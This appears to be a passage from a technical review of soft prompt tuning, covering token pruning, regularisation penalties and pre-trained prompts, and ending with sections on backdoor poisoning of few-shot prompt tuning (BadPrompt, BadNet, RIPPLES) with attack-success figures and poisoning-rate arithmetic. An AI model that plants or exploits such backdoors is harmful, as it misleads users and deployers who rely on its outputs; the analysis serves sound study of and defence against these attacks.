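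The derivative also describes only the effect of a slight change in scale, while pruning removes the token's content altogether. T5 normalises the length of each vector before every attention step, so lengthening a prompt token by 1% has almost no effect on the first attention step, whereas removing its content may have a large effect.

### Scores from 32 examples

The scores are also noisy when there are few examples. Dropping example 1 from the table lowers token 1's score from 0.25 to 0.17 and raises token 3's from 0.20 to 0.23, which reverses their order.

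For a rough idea of the noise with 32 examples, suppose a token's derivatives follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation of their absolute values is then about 0.76 times the mean, and the relative standard error of the score is

$$\frac{0.76}{\sqrt{32}} \approx 13\%$$

If two tokens' true scores differ by 10% and their errors are independent, a developer with 32 examples would rank them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. With the 2,500 training examples of RTE, the standard error falls to 1.5% and this mistake is very unlikely. In practice, a hard example may raise the scores of all tokens together, which would make the ranking somewhat more reliable than this estimate.

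Overfitting makes the estimate worse because examples that the model already classifies with near certainty have almost no gradient, so they add almost nothing to any score. If each example has a one-in-eight chance of still having a sizeable gradient, and these gradients are about equal, the relative standard error rises to about 47% and the ranking depends on the three or four reviews that the prompt has not yet memorised. This matters beyond pruning because Zheng and colleagues later used the same score to decide where in a soft prompt to place a backdoor.

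Fang Ma and colleagues ran one low-data test, in which they trained a 20-token prompt on T5-XL using 32 examples per task, drawn with one fixed random seed.

| Task | Soft prompt, 32 examples | XPrompt, 32 examples | Gain | Gain with full data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 69.81 | 70.23 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| WiC | 60.81 | 62.85 | 2.04 | 2.66 |
| RTE | 66.08 | 67.87 | 1.79 | 3.63 |

(In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.) They take these results to show that XPrompt helps even though overfitting is severe with so little data. But the average gain is 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 on the same tasks with full data. If pruning helped mainly by reducing overfitting, it should have helped more with 32 examples. The noisier scores could have hidden some of that advantage, so the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

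The gains are also uncertain. On RTE, the 1.79-point gain amounts to five of the 278 validation examples. A single seed is weak evidence, because Gu and colleagues found that the same kind of prompt can vary by 15 points between runs on SST-2. Each result also comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the full validation set, which is 9 to 100 times as large as the training set, so the setup would not count as few-shot by Gao and colleagues' standard.

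### Redundant or harmful?

The full-data results have a similar weakness. Because SuperGLUE restricts access to its test labels, Fang Ma and colleagues report scores on the validation set, and they seem to have used the same set to choose the pruning rate. Picking the best of nine or more versions on the examples used for the final score would produce some gain even if pruning did nothing. Some of these validation sets are also tiny. On T5-XL, the gain is five of 104 examples on WSC and one of 57 on CB.

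Their controls are more informative. One used only the low-scoring parts of the prompt, another used a random selection of parts, and a third used a new prompt trained at the same length as the pruned one.

| Prompt for T5-XL | WiC | WSC | RTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 tokens | 74.29 | 86.53 | 89.16 |
| High-scoring parts (XPrompt) | 76.95 | 91.34 | 92.79 |
| Low-scoring parts | 73.02 | 85.57 | 89.16 |
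| Random parts | 74.45 | 86.53 | 90.61 |
| New prompt, reduced length | 73.82 | 87.50 | 88.80 |

XPrompt beats random selection by 2.2 to 4.8 points, which is the best evidence that its scores help identify what to prune. Retraining alone can't explain the difference, since the randomly pruned prompts were also retrained. The choice of pruning rate might explain part of it, if random selection was tried only once.

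The claim that the discarded parts do harm has less support. On RTE they make up 98.75% of the prompt, and on their own they score exactly as well as the whole prompt. On WSC they make up 85% and get one more example wrong than the whole prompt. Most of the prompt looks redundant rather than harmful, which would also explain why random pruning doesn't lower scores.

Fang Ma and colleagues also state that the new shorter prompt does worse on average than the full one, but their figures for the two on these tasks are nearly equal, at 83.4% and 83.3%.

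XPrompt improved accuracy and saved parameters, but these experiments don't show whether it narrowed the generalisation gap, because none compares training and test loss before and after pruning. Accuracy may have improved because the pruned prompt fitted the training set better, given its good starting point and second round of training.

### Starting with a shorter prompt

A cheaper way to limit the fit would be to train fewer tokens from the start. Fang Ma and colleagues trained prompts of three lengths on T5-XL, with and without pruning. Averaged over WSC, CB, COPA and RTE, their results come to:

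| Tokens at the start | Without pruning | With pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| 20 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 89.9 | 92.9 |

Without pruning, halving the prompt from 20 tokens to 10 lowered performance by three points, so too many parameters can't have been the main problem here. Yet a pruned 10-token prompt did better than an unpruned 100-token one. It may be easier to train many parameters and keep the useful ones than to train a few and hope they are all useful. These training sets have 250 to 2,500 examples, though, so the best length could be different with 32.

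Later work gives no simple rule for prompt length. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) trained soft prompts of different lengths on three tasks and found no significant correlation between length and final performance. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) compared lengths on a pathfinding task with small Pythia models. On the 410-million-parameter model, a 64-token prompt ended with a higher loss (0.588) than a 16-token prompt (0.544). The paper considers overfitting unlikely on this task and suggests that training stopped too early for the longer prompt. That explanation conflicts with the linear approximation used earlier, in which extra tokens never slow the fit.

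The clearest few-shot evidence against long prompts comes from the object-detection experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*. For pictures of lacrosse, average precision peaked at 24.3 with one token and fell by more than half with eight. On another data set, average precision fell from 27.6 with no soft prompt to 5.9 with eight tokens. On a collection of rare objects, it rose from 22.4 to 25.7 with one token but fell to 20.7 with three.

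These are mostly single runs, without training losses that would distinguish overfitting from unstable training. The effect also depended on where the tokens were placed. For aerial pictures of airports, accuracy fell as the number of tokens increased when they came between the image and the text, but rose up to eight tokens when the text came first.

A developer can try several lengths and keep the best, but this choice can itself overfit. The same paper searched over length, learning rate and other settings for Gemma-4-12B, choosing among them on examples held out from the 10-shot set. The chosen prompts beat the frozen model by an average of 11.0 points on those examples but by only 0.8 on the test set, where they did worse than no soft prompt on three of eight data sets. A similar search was more reliable on Qwen3-VL. Choosing an XPrompt pruning rate with 32 validation reviews carries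 the same risk, since with nine rates at two levels there are many chances to pick one that scored well by luck.

### Pruning in vision models and after

*E^2VPT* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies almost the same procedure to image classifiers. It puts trainable vectors in front of the image patches at every layer of a frozen vision transformer. It scores the vectors with the same formula, removes whole vectors and then segments of those that remain, and retrains what is left. Each vector is divided into eight segments instead of 16. The method also adds a second kind of prompt inside the attention mechanism, so its main reported gains are hard to attribute to pruning.

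Han and colleagues separate the two on a pair of data sets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and NABirds photographs of birds.

| Method | SVHN (%) | NABirds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input prompts only | 78.1 | 84.2 |
| Input prompts, pruned | 79.0 | 84.2 |
| Input and attention prompts | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| Input and attention prompts, pruned | 85.3 | 84.6 |

Most of the improvement on SVHN comes from the attention prompts. Pruning removes between a third and two thirds of the input prompts, but it adds only 0.9 to 1.5 points on SVHN and almost nothing on NABirds. Han and colleagues aimed to save parameters without losing accuracy, and they succeeded. Their comparisons use test accuracy, so they give no direct evidence about the generalisation gap. The setting is also not few-shot, since the SVHN task has 1,000 training images.

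In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues still describe XPrompt as working well in both data-rich and few-shot settings, though the original paper's only few-shot evidence is the three single-seed results above. Some newer work shrinks the soft prompt without choosing among its tokens. *Efficient and Effective Prompt Tuning via Prompt Decomposition and Compressed Outer Product* (2025) builds the prompt from smaller factors. On the 11-billion-parameter T5, this cut trainable parameters by 91% and improved performance by 5.6% over a plain soft prompt. The paper also claims good few-shot results, but as with XPrompt, having fewer parameters does not by itself show that the method reduces overfitting.

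Other recent pruning methods work on text prompts. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) removes tokens from written prompts by hill climbing, and considers gradient-based scores and attention weights as faster guides. *DiffuMask* (2026) starts from prompts with 32 worked examples and drops whole examples before individual tokens. XPrompt also prunes larger units first, but *DiffuMask* uses its examples as text in the prompt and trains no token vectors on them. Such a prompt can still fit its examples too closely, but not by memorising them through gradient descent, as a soft prompt can.

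## Regularising soft prompts in ordinary few-shot tuning

Regularisation restricts a soft prompt during training, whereas pruning removes parts of it afterwards. Usually the developer adds a penalty *R* to the loss on the labelled examples:

$$L(P) = L_{\text{fit}}(P) + \lambda R(P)$$

A larger weight *λ* reduces the penalty but makes the prompt fit the examples less closely. Some penalties measure how much the model's output differs from its output with a hand-written prompt, and others are computed from the prompt vectors. A developer can also regularise without changing the loss, by adding noise during training or starting from a better prompt.

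### New examples and new classes

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, where a soft prompt can fail in two ways. Suppose a developer trains one on 16 photographs of each of 20 dog breeds. It may overfit those photographs and do badly on new ones of the same breeds. Or it may do well on the new photographs but badly on breeds that were not in the training set, which a user can add to CLIP by typing their names. A film-review classifier has fixed classes, so only the first kind of failure applies to it.

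The usual CLIP benchmark splits the classes of each data set into two groups, trains on one group and tests on both. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses it on 11 data sets, with different numbers of examples, to compare CoOp with the paper's own method, KgCoOp. CoOp here trains four shared vectors, and KgCoOp adds a penalty.

| Examples per class | CoOp, trained classes (%) | KgCoOp, trained classes (%) | CoOp, new classes (%) | KgCoOp, new classes (%) |
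| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| 8 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 68.4 | 73.9 |
| 16 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 68.0 | 73.6 |

CoOp's accuracy on trained classes rises by four points as examples are added, which is consistent with overfitting to few examples being part of the problem. Its accuracy on new classes hardly changes, so more examples of the trained classes don't fix poor transfer. CLIP with a hand-written prompt scores 74.2% on the new classes, higher than either method.

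Many papers combine the two accuracies into a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which doesn't show which one improved. The word "overfitting" can also mislead. Yao and colleagues describe a rival method with high accuracy on trained classes as seriously overfitting them, but they measured that accuracy on test photographs, so the high score is evidence against overfitting to the training examples.

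For few-shot overfitting, the trained-class columns matter most. KgCoOp's penalty helped with four examples and hurt with eight or 16, which makes sense if a restriction is most useful when data are scarcest. The size of the four-shot gain is doubtful, though, because KgCoOp unexpectedly gets worse when the number of examples doubles, and the harmonic mean printed for its four-shot result fits 78.9% better than the reported 79.9%.

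A separate test with four examples of every class and no new classes gives a cleaner comparison. KgCoOp averaged 74.5% accuracy and CoOp 73.6%. KgCoOp did better on seven data sets and worse on four, and Food101 alone accounted for about two fifths of the total gain. So the penalty improves accuracy by about one point on known classes, compared with more than five on new classes.

### Staying close to hand-written text

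KgCoOp compares two vectors for each trained class. The text encoder produces **w**_i from the learned prompt and the class name, and **w**_i^hand from "a photo of a" and the class name. With *N* trained classes, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{hand}} \rVert^2$$

Yao and colleagues chose this penalty after noticing that CoOp lost more accuracy on new classes in data sets where it had moved the class vectors further. Both the distance and the drop in accuracy were largest on DTD, a data set of textures. All classes share the same prompt tokens, so a prompt that keeps the trained classes' vectors near their original positions will probably do the same for new classes.

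An invented example shows what the weight does. Suppose training moves every class vector a distance *u* in one direction, where *u* = 0 is the hand-written prompt and *u* = 1 is where the labelled examples alone would take it. Let the loss on the examples be 2(1 − *u*)² and the penalty be *u*². The total, 2(1 − *u*)² + *λu*², is smallest at

$$u = \frac{2}{2+\lambda}$$

A photograph's margin is the score of the right class minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class, so CLIP is correct when the margin is positive. In a hypothetical example with two photographs, the margin is *u* − 0.2 for the one from a trained class and 0.3 − 0.5*u* for the one from a new class.

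| Weight *λ* | Movement *u* | Margin, trained class | Margin, new class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 18 | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.25 |

With no penalty, CLIP classifies only the trained class correctly, and with a very large penalty it classifies only the new class correctly. With a penalty weight of 2, it classifies both correctly because the trained class's margin can shrink somewhat without causing an error.

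The real measurements follow a similar pattern. Yao and colleagues list the penalty's value on ImageNet for seven settings of its weight *λ*. The square root of each value, divided by the square root of the value at *λ* = 0, gives the distance the class vectors moved relative to training without the penalty.

| Weight *λ* | Distance from the formula | Measured distance | Harmonic mean (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
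| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 76.3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 76.9 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 76.8 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 76.8 |

The harmonic means seem to be averages over all 11 data sets. Any weight from 4 to 10 works about equally well. Setting *λ* = 0 should be the same method as CoOp, but it scores 75.4%, while CoOp scores 74.6% in the main comparison. The differences between weights from 4 to 10 are smaller than this 0.8-point gap.

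The main results give the accuracy at three weights, if the hand-written prompt stands for an infinite one.

| Weight *λ* | Trained classes (%) | New classes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (CoOp) | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| 8 (KgCoOp) | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| Infinite (hand-written prompt) | 69.3 | 74.2 |

With a regularisation weight of 8, the prompt keeps 86% of CoOp's gain on trained classes and avoids 90% of its loss on new ones. On ImageNet, the class vectors move less than a fifth as far as CoOp's. This suggests that most of the useful learning happens close to the hand-written prompt and that moving further mainly harms new classes.

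ArGue uses relative closeness. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *ArGue*, asked GPT-3 for visual attributes of each class, such as a cat's long tail, and put each one into both a soft and a hand-written prompt. Let **s** be the text vector of a soft prompt and **t** that of a hand-written one, for class *c* and attribute *j*. The penalty is

$$R = -\sum_{c,j} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{s}_{c,j}, \mathbf{t}_{c,j})/\tau)}{\sum_{c',j'} \exp(\cos(\mathbf{s}_{c,j}, \mathbf{t}_{c',j'})/\tau)}$$

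where *τ* is a constant. The penalty is small when each soft prompt is closer to its own hand-written counterpart than to any other. All the soft prompts can therefore drift together, as long as they stay easy to match.

Adding this penalty raised accuracy on new classes from 75.5% to 77.6% and left accuracy on trained classes unchanged at 83.5%. A third of the gain came from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset. The attributes themselves raised new-class accuracy far more, since plain CoOp scored 63.2% on new classes in this comparison. Yao and colleagues report 68.0% for CoOp in the same kind of test, so gains over CoOp are not comparable across papers.

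ArGue's full version also penalises confident answers to prompts such as "the background of a cat", which should favour no class. The printed loss has the wrong sign, because minimising it would make the answers less uniform. Adding the penalty raised accuracy by another 0.7 points on new classes and 0.1 points on trained classes.

Ghosal, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *IntCoOp*, used a separate target for every training photograph. A captioning model supplies an adjective, such as "green" for a tree frog, and the developer puts it into 80 hand-written prompts. The penalty is the average distance from the learned prompt's text vector to theirs:

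$$R = \frac{1}{80}\sum_{i=1}^{80} \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{t}_i \rVert_1$$

This distance adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. IntCoOp also trains a small network to predict the adjective from each image, and it adapts the prompt to that image. Across ten data sets, its accuracy averaged 83.8% on training classes and 78.2% on new ones, compared with 83.0% and 65.4% for CoOp.

The penalty's share of that improvement is unclear, and the method seems very sensitive to its weights. Ghosal and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two weights. The best gave a harmonic mean of 80.75%, and the other 15 scored between 75.1% and 77.3%. Doubling the penalty's weight from the best setting lowered the score to 77.3%. A developer with a small validation set would have trouble finding such a sharp peak. KgCoOp did not have one.

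Ghosal and colleagues also report 79.0% for IntCoOp and 76.1% for KgCoOp with four examples per class. They describe both as harmonic means over trained and new classes. But their figures for CoOp and KgCoOp match those Yao and colleagues reported for known classes only, on all ten data sets. Either the description is wrong or the table compares two different measures, so the results provide little evidence about overfitting to few examples.

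These penalties would need a small change for the film-review example. RoBERTa's scoring vectors for the label words are already fixed, so the developer would instead keep the vector at the blank close to the value it takes with a hand-written prompt. This could help because an untrained hand-written prompt did better on SST-2 than the 16-shot soft prompt.

### Learning how strongly to regularise

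A single weight applies the penalty equally to every part of the prompt, even where it conflicts with learning the task. *Prompt Learning via Meta-Regularization* (Park, Ko and Kim, 2024) proposes ProMetaR, which learns a separate penalty strength for each number in the prompt. Its penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in CLIP's image and class vectors.

At each step, the developer splits the batch by class into a training part and a validation part. The training part gives two gradients, **g** for the loss and **g**_R for the penalty. A small neural network takes both and produces a vector **a** of strengths between 0 and 1. The developer makes a trial update with learning rate *α*:

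$$\hat{P} = P - \alpha\,(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{a} \odot \mathbf{g}_R)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The loss on the validation part after this trial then determines how to change both the prompt and the network. To a first approximation, that loss is

$$L_{\text{val}}(\hat{P}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(P) - \alpha\,\mathbf{g}_{\text{val}} \cdot \mathbf{g} - \alpha\,\mathbf{g}_{\text{val}} \cdot (\mathbf{a} \odot \mathbf{g}_R)$$

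Suppose the penalty's gradient for one number in the prompt is 0.5 and the validation gradient is 0.2. With *α* = 0.1, applying the penalty in full lowers the validation loss by 0.01, so the network learns to increase the penalty's strength. If the validation gradient were −0.2, the same change would raise the loss by 0.01, and the network would learn to reduce the strength.

Park and colleagues tested ProMetaR with 16 examples per class on a method that trains prompts in several layers of both CLIP encoders.

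| Training | Trained classes (%) | New classes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 82.5 | 73.4 |
| Penalty with a fixed weight | 84.0 | 75.7 |
| ProMetaR | 84.4 | 76.9 |

The fixed penalty accounts for most of the improvement. ProMetaR also includes the validation step and a way of mixing examples, so the learned strengths explain only part of its lead over the fixed penalty. When Park and colleagues removed only the learned penalty, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on trained classes and 1.6 on new ones.

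The fixed penalty here raised accuracy on trained classes, whereas KgCoOp's penalty with 16 examples did not. This may be because prompts in many layers have more room to overfit than CoOp's four vectors.

Park and colleagues also define a "task overfitting score", which is the gain over the hand-written prompt on trained classes minus the gain on new ones. They note that ProMetaR helps most where this score is high. The highest score, 36.9 on EuroSAT, comes almost entirely from a 36.2-point gain on test images of trained classes, while accuracy on new classes fell by only 0.7 points. A prompt can therefore get a high overfitting score mainly by learning its own task well.

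### Constraining the prompt vectors

A developer can also penalise the prompt vectors directly. The simplest choice is an L2 penalty on their lengths, Σ‖**p**_k‖², which pulls each token towards zero. A pairwise-distance penalty depends on how far apart the tokens are. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* compares both with a topological penalty proposed in February 2026.

The idea comes from treating the prompt tokens as points and linking those that are closer than some threshold. As the threshold grows, groups of points merge, and loops form and later fill in. In the paper's measurements, prompts with fewer loops tended to be more accurate. The penalty has two parts:

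$$R_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[a\max(0,\delta - D_{ij})^2 + b\max(0, D_{ij}-\zeta)^2\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *D_ij* is the distance between tokens *i* and *j*, and *s_i* is a smooth estimate of the distance from token *i* to its nearest neighbour. *R*₀ encourages even spacing. *R*₁ penalises pairs closer than *δ* or further apart than *ζ*, and *a* and *b* set the strengths of these two penalties.

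Both limits are weighted averages of the distances in the current prompt, with *δ* favouring short distances and *ζ* long ones. *R*₁ has an effect only if the weighting is soft. As the weighting gets sharper, *δ* approaches the smallest distance and *ζ* the largest, until no pair falls outside the limits and the penalty disappears.

The comparison covers five language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks, with ten training examples and 100 test items for each. Averaging the 15 results for each method gives:

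| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Soft prompt, no added penalty | 40.5 |
| L2 penalty | 41.0 |
| Pairwise-distance penalty | 42.8 |
| Dynamic Prompt Corruption | 45.2 |
| Topological penalty | 45.7 |

Dynamic Prompt Corruption checks how the soft prompt affects the model's reasoning and masks the parts that interfere, instead of adding a penalty. The topological penalty beats it by only half a point, and the main table doesn't show the spread between runs. With 100 test items, sampling error alone is around five points for an accuracy near 50%, though averaging 15 results reduces it.

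The topological penalty may simply make training easier; it doesn't seem to work by limiting how closely the prompt fits the training problems. With the penalty, Gemma-2B-IT needed 62 iterations instead of 118 to get every mathematics training problem right. The penalty also doesn't limit how far the prompt moves as a whole, because shifting all the tokens by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

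### Noise and dropout

A developer can also disturb the prompt at random during training, so that it can't depend on exact values. If each number in the prompt receives independent normal noise with standard deviation *σ*, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L(P+\varepsilon)] \approx L(P) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The extra term is large when small changes to the prompt raise the loss sharply. Noise therefore favours prompts that tolerate disturbance, which are also the ones with tighter PAC-Bayes bounds.

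Dropout removes whole tokens at random. Suppose each token disappears with probability *q* and otherwise grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*), so that its average stays the same. Using the mask *γ_k* from the importance score, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(P) + \frac{q}{2(1-q)}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \gamma_k^2}$$

With 20 tokens and *q* = 0.1, each step drops two tokens on average, so training discourages solutions that depend on every token. The approximation is rough because removing a token is not a small change. Neither formula shows whether the disturbance helps more than it interferes with learning from 32 examples.

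Park and colleagues tested a related technique, in which they mixed the features of a validation image with those of a training image and mixed the labels in the same proportions, so that an example could be 70% one class and 30% another. Adding this mixing to the validation step, without the learned penalty, raised accuracy by 0.5 points on trained classes and 2.2 points on new ones. Because mixing alters the examples instead of the prompt, this is only indirect evidence that adding noise to the prompt would help.

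Dynamic Prompt Corruption is also an imperfect comparison, because it masks selectively. According to Li and colleagues, PT-MoE combines several prompts and adds normally distributed noise to the network that selects among them, but not to the prompt vectors.

### A better starting point

In Pre-trained Prompt Tuning, Gu and colleagues first train the prompt on other tasks with the model frozen, then continue on the 32 examples with the usual loss and no penalty. If the new starting point is already near a good prompt, training can change the prompt less and rely less on quirks of the examples.

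The first set of tasks is built from 10 gigabytes of web text. To prepare for sentence-pair tasks, the prompt learns to classify two sentences as adjacent, from the same document but not adjacent, or from different documents. To prepare for sentiment tasks, it learns to predict labels that a smaller model has assigned to the text. That model was fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews, so this version indirectly uses labelled sentiment data.

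The table gives results for T5-XXL with 32 training examples, averaged over five runs. SST-5 contains film reviews graded on a five-point scale, and RACE-m has reading-comprehension questions from middle-school exams.

| Task | Plain soft prompt | Pre-trained Prompt Tuning | All weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-5 | 32.3 | 50.2 | 40.6 |
| RACE-m | 34.7 | 60.0 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ | 61.0 | 66.4 | 80.8 |
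| RTE | 53.5 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| CB (F1 score) | 50.7 | 71.2 | 86.5 |

Among these five tasks, the pre-trained prompt beat full-model tuning only on SST-5, where the pre-training used sentiment labels. It also beat full-model tuning on SST-2, another sentiment task, and on all seven Chinese data sets in the paper, which were tested with a different model. The labels can't explain the whole benefit, though. Gu and colleagues also pre-trained a version only to pick the next sentence from several candidates. It reached 94.4% on SST-2, slightly more than the version with sentiment labels, but did worse on SST-5, at 46.0%.

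Pre-training the prompt helps less as the number of examples grows. On RACE-m and CB, the pre-trained prompt was consistently better with 32 to 128 examples, but the methods were close by 256. With the full SST-2 dataset, it led by only 0.1 points. Pre-training also made runs much more consistent, cutting the spread on 32-shot SST-2 from 15.5 points to 0.3. This suggests it fixes unreliable training as well as, or instead of, overfitting.

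SPoT, another method in the survey by Li and colleagues, starts from prompts trained on labelled source tasks. One version starts from a single general prompt. Another compares early prompt checkpoints to find the most similar source task, then starts from that task's finished prompt.

### Tokens, whole prompts and outputs

Few of these methods identify individual tokens that have gone wrong, as pruning tries to do.

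| Method | What it restricts | Where it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KgCoOp, ArGue, IntCoOp | Distance from hand-written text | Text encoder's output |
| ProMetaR | Change in image and class vectors | Encoders' output, with a strength for each number in the prompt |
| L2 penalty | Length of each vector | Individual tokens |
| Pairwise-distance and topological penalties | Distances between vectors | Relations between tokens |
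| Random noise | Sensitivity to small changes | Every number in the prompt |
| Token dropout | Dependence on any one token | Individual tokens |
| Pre-trained Prompt Tuning | Starting point | Whole prompt |

SubPT, which limits the directions in which training can move the prompt, also acts on the whole prompt.

None of the experiments above trained on poisoned data. The closest is a test by Ghosal and colleagues, who gave the training images adjectives that didn't fit, such as "green" for a cheese pizza, but kept the class labels correct. IntCoOp's harmonic mean on ImageNet fell from 74.3% to 63.3%, below the 70.2% of CLIP with a hand-written prompt. Regularising a prompt towards text can therefore reduce accuracy when the text is wrong. The test had no trigger or target class, so it didn't measure attack success.

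ProMetaR could be particularly vulnerable to poisoned examples because its training and validation parts come from the same batch. If both contain triggered examples with the target label, learning the backdoor lowers the validation loss. The network would then learn to weaken the penalty wherever it hinders learning the backdoor. Avoiding this would require validation examples that the attacker has not tampered with.

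## How relabelled examples distort a small training set

Poisoning can lower clean accuracy even when the prompt does not overfit, because relabelling changes how many examples each class has. Zheng and colleagues say this imbalance is not critical in ordinary tuning but is very harmful in few-shot prompt tuning.

### Counting the labels

Suppose a task has *n* classes with *m* clean examples each. The attacker takes a fraction *a* of the examples from every class except the target class, makes copies with the trigger, and gives the copies the target label. The number of examples with the target label becomes

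$$m + m\,a\,(n-1)$$

while every other class still has *m*. On SST-2, *n* is 2 and *m* is 16. If *a* is 0.5 and the target class is negative, the attacker relabels 8 positive reviews, which makes 24 negative examples against 16 positive ones.

More classes make the imbalance worse. With the same *a* on the five-class SST-5, the attacker takes 8 examples from each of the four non-target classes. The target label then has 48 examples and every other label has 16, so the target's share of the training set rises from 20% to 43%.

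A model trained on uneven classes tends to learn their proportions. In the simplest case, the imbalance multiplies the odds of the target class, relative to any other class, by 1 + *a*(*n* − 1). On SST-2 this factor is 1.5. If a model trained on balanced classes would have rated a clean positive review 55% positive, the imbalance changes the odds of positive to negative from 55 to 45 to 55 to 67.5. The probability of "positive" drops to 45%, and the model misclassifies the review. A review at 65% drops to 55% and is still classified correctly. On SST-5 the factor is 3, so the model classifies a non-target review correctly only if balanced training would have made its true class look more than three times as likely as the target.

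This calculation assumes that the prompt doesn't distinguish triggered reviews from clean ones. If it distinguished them perfectly, the 8 extra examples would not affect clean reviews, which still number 16 in each class. The damage therefore depends on how well the prompt has learned the trigger. The same imbalance does less damage in large data sets, perhaps because the prompt has more examples from which to learn the difference.

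### Imbalance, contradiction and overfitting

Overfitting also lowers clean accuracy, but it doesn't inherently bias errors towards one class. Imbalance does, by making the model misclassify inputs from other classes as the target class. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each class with RoBERTa-large on SST-2. As they poisoned more reviews, accuracy on the non-target class and overall accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy on the target class and attack success rose. Overfitting alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

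Contradictory labels could also produce this effect. A triggered copy of a positive review keeps much of the original's content but is labelled negative. If the prompt hasn't been tuned to pick up the trigger, 8 of the 24 examples with positive content are in effect mislabelled. A simple control would add 8 ordinary negative reviews instead, giving the same 24 negative and 16 positive labels without contradictions. Zheng and colleagues don't report this control, so their curves can't separate the effect of contradictory labels from that of class imbalance.

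### Copies and replacements

The contradiction is more severe when the attacker replaces clean examples instead of adding copies, because replacement removes clean evidence as well as adding misleading labels. Cai and colleagues replace examples in BadPrompt, picking them at random from the whole training set. On a two-class task, about half of these examples will already belong to the target class and keep their label.

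The table shows how many target and non-target labels result from poisoning some of the 32 SST-2 reviews.

| Poisoned reviews | Share of the original 32 | Copies added, all from the other class | Replaced, all from the other class | Replaced at random, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18 to 16 | 18 to 14 | 17 to 15 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 20 to 16 | 20 to 12 | 18 to 14 |
| 6 | 18.75% | 22 to 16 | 22 to 10 | 19 to 13 |
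| 8 | 25% | 24 to 16 | 24 to 8 | 20 to 12 |
| 10 | 31.25% | 26 to 16 | 26 to 6 | 21 to 11 |

If the attacker replaces 8 of the 16 positive reviews with relabelled versions, half of the positive content is labelled positive and half negative. If the tuned prompt does not respond to the trigger, these labels provide no basis for classifying a positive review as positive. An attacker who adds relabelled copies and keeps the originals produces the same even split only after copying all 16.

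The shares in the table come from dividing by 32. Cai and colleagues list each of the last three rates as 18.75%, which must be a mistake. The same correction applies to their tests on TREC, a set of questions in six classes, where they poisoned 6 to 30 of 96 examples.

Poisoning rates are hard to compare between papers. For 8 copied reviews, Zheng and colleagues' *a* is 50%, because they divide by the 16 examples of the non-target class. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) divides by the size of the final training set, which would give 8 of 40, or 20%. In that paper's own set-up, poisoned examples replace clean ones instead of adding to them, so the rate would be 8 of 32, or 25%.

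### Raising the number of poisoned examples

Cai and colleagues tested five attacks, poisoning 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of 32 examples. They mainly attacked DART, which trains the model's weights along with the prompt. The attacks were BadPrompt and adaptations of four older ones. BadNet uses rare words as triggers. RIPPLES does too, but adds a penalty and a special way of setting starting values. LWS swaps words for synonyms, and EP alters the vector of a single trigger word.

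In most cases, poisoning more examples raised attack success and lowered clean accuracy. BadNet and RIPPLES began with fairly high clean accuracy and lost much of it. The clean accuracy of EP and LWS stayed near 50% on the two-class tasks however many examples Cai and colleagues poisoned. BadPrompt's clean accuracy hardly fell, and on three of the five data sets its attack success was above 97% with only two poisoned examples.

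Cai and colleagues give exact figures in their appendix. For each attack, they tried different numbers of poisoned examples, from 1 to 10 on the two-class tasks, and reported the best result, so these figures are not points on the curves. The table shows SST-2 results for DART and P-tuning, the other continuous-prompt method they attacked.

| Attack | DART, clean accuracy (%) | DART, attack success (%) | P-tuning, clean accuracy (%) | P-tuning, attack success (%) |
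| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.5 | – | 92.2 | – |
| EP | 51.3 | 100.0 | 51.6 | 99.5 |
| LWS | 50.9 | 100.0 | 51.1 | 98.8 |
| RIPPLES | 62.8 | 90.5 | 58.6 | 99.7 |
| BadNet | 73.8 | 88.7 | 79.7 | 93.3 |
| BadPrompt | 92.0 | 97.1 | 92.2 | 99.2 |

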